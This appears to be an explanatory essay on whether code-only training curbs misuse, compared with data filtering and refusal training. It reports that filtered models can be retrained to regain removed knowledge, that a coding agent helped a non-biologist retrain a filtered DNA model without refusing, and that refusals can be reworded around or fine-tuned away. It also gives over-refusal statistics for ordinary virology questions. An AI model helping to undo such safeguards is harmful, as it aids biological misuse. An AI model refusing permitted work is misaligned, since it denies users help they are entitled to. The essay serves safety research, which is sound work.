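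Some programming tasks come with a full specification. A model can translate a program from one language to another, complete a line, make a function run faster or prove that a program meets a formal description without knowing what the program is for. Code-only training could be practical for tools that do only these tasks. However, these tasks make up a small part of what people now ask of coding agents, and even JetBrains added Wikipedia to the training data of its line-completion model.

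### Putting the knowledge back

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further. Starting with code doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning other subjects later, since Aryabumi and colleagues' code-first model caught up with their text-only model on world knowledge.

Training only on code provides some protection, because an attacker would need billions of tokens and a lot of computing to teach the model general knowledge. Teaching it a single dangerous subject would take less, but still more than teaching that subject to a filtered text model, which already knows ordinary biology. The attacker could also avoid this work by starting with one of the many general models whose parameters are public. Compared with those models, a code-only model gives an attacker very little, except in computer security.

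Researchers have found ways to make knowledge harder to restore without giving up general text. Rathi and Radford compared their token filter with a method that suppresses knowledge after training. In their largest models, attackers needed about 13 times as much medical text to undo the filter as to undo the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they adjusted the model's parameters to worsen its predictions of medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training on such papers as one trained with filtering alone. The model was small, and medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, but the result suggests that a targeted method can keep a model ignorant of one subject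 more durably than training on code alone.

### Coding skill as a way into biology

A model that knew no biology could still help someone do biology, because programs now do part of the work. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black examined this possibility in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They distinguish chatbots, which can explain biology to beginners, from specialised biological models, which help experts predict or design molecules. A coding agent connects the two because it can operate a biological model, modify it or help build a new one.

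One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to retrain Evo 2, the DNA model with some viruses filtered out of its training data. The agent did most of the difficult work in a weekend and never refused. The retrained model got better at predicting the kind of sequences the filter had removed. Righetti and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is an increasingly fragile safeguard for biological models, because its protection relied partly on retraining being difficult.

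The experiment was small, and the improvement on sequences the model had not seen in retraining was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). It had no comparison group working without an agent, the engineer already knew how to train models, and the researchers could use published training code. They think the risk from this model is probably low, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks. They also suspect that a shortage of good biological data limits harmful uses more than a shortage of programming skill does.

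Code-only training might have made the agent less helpful. Righetti and colleagues note that current coding assistants learn biology as well as programming, and this one read research papers and found suitable data on its own. A model without that background would need a user who could supply the relevant research and data. But it could still install the software, fix the errors and run the training, which used to take an expert. Hubinger described the general problem in 2020, warning that a model confined to one field might create other models that were not. This concern is more immediate for a code model than it was for STEM AI, because a code model is meant to write software. Righetti and colleagues recommend safeguards that include checking users' identities, restricting access to dangerous datasets and screening orders for synthetic DNA. All of these would work regardless of what the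 coding agent knows.

### Whether a model has to recognise danger to refuse it

Developers usually want a model to decline a dangerous request and answer a harmless one that resembles it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model does this better if it has learned the dangerous answers. They trained general models further on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Then they taught each model to answer a hazardous question when the marker was present and refuse it when the marker was absent. Users never get the marker, so in normal use the model should refuse these questions.

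They compared this with ordinary refusal training and with an unlearning method that suppresses hazardous knowledge. The table shows how their main 14-billion-parameter model answered open-ended questions.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Ordinary virology questions refused (%) | Ordinary virology questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these methods | 0.5 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
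| Refusal training | 94.7 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Unlearning | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Marker method | 87.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |

Lee and colleagues measure how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart with

selectivity = 1 − (share of ordinary questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Based on the table, refusal training scores about 0.49 and the marker method about 0.66. To test whether knowledge explained the difference, the researchers trained some models on wrong answers. In multiple-choice tests, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

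This supports their view but doesn't settle whether it holds for code-only models. The less knowledgeable models in that test had learned wrong answers, which is different from having no training on the subject. All of them also started as general models with a lot of biology knowledge.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of some models' training data to reduce their medical knowledge. They then trained each model, including an unfiltered one, to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained on text with the medical words blanked out refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. They probably learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. Models trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at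 telling one branch of medicine from another.

Nearly everything except programming is unfamiliar to a code-only model. It could probably learn to decline all questions about biology, which would be acceptable in a programming tool. It would have more trouble distinguishing a vaccine researcher's script from a dangerous one, because both would look to it like ordinary Python with unfamiliar names.

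A model with no dangerous facts to reveal doesn't need to refuse requests for them, which is a good argument for ignorance. But relying on ignorance instead of refusal is risky when the ignorance is incomplete. With the unlearning method in the table, the model got most of the hazardous questions wrong, yet at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for the marker method. The argument also doesn't cover requests where the user supplies the dangerous knowledge and the model supplies the programming.

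### Code alone, filtered text or refusals

A developer worried about misuse has three main options. The entries for code-only training are partly guesses, because nobody has tested such a model for hazardous knowledge.

| | Code-only training | Broad training with filtering | Broad training with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Poor general knowledge and less understanding of what users want | Some lost knowledge in related subjects, and retraining when the list of dangers changes | Refusals of harmless requests, and constant upkeep |
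| Protection in biology and chemistry | Probably good | Good in tests on fairly small models | Good until someone gets round the refusals |
| Protection against computer attacks | None | Hardly tested | Partial |
| Protection if attackers have the parameters | Good at first, but further training can undo it | Good at first, but further training can undo it | Very little |

For biology and chemistry, filtering the training data looks better than training on code alone. The strict filter that O'Brien and colleagues used hardly reduced general knowledge, while StarCoderBase showed less than half the general knowledge of a comparable text model, even with all the prose in its training data. A code-only model might know even less about hazardous biology than a filtered one, but the filtered model already scored at chance on the hardest version of the test.

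The one real advantage of code-only training is that nobody has to list the dangerous subjects. A filter removes only the subjects its designers thought of, while a code corpus already leaves out most of psychology, military history and toxicology. The advantage is limited because programmers write software for all of these fields. A careful developer would still have to filter the code, with tools that researchers have tested almost entirely on prose.

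Refusals preserve the most knowledge and suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but they also annoy users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests, CyberScoop reported. Attackers can often get past refusals by rewording their requests, and attackers who have the model's parameters can remove the refusals with a little further training.

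No developer appears to have restricted a model to code for safety reasons in 2025 or 2026. Developers that narrowed their training data, as ByteDance did for Seed-Coder, were trying to build a better programming model. Those concerned about misuse have combined broad training with other measures. According to documentation quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of a model it released with open weights in 2025. Anthropic's efforts to limit the cybersecurity skills of its Opus models come closest to domain restriction, but they remove one skill from a general model instead of confining the model to one field. For its strongest system, Anthropic relied on access controls. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while vetted organisations could use the same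 system with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.
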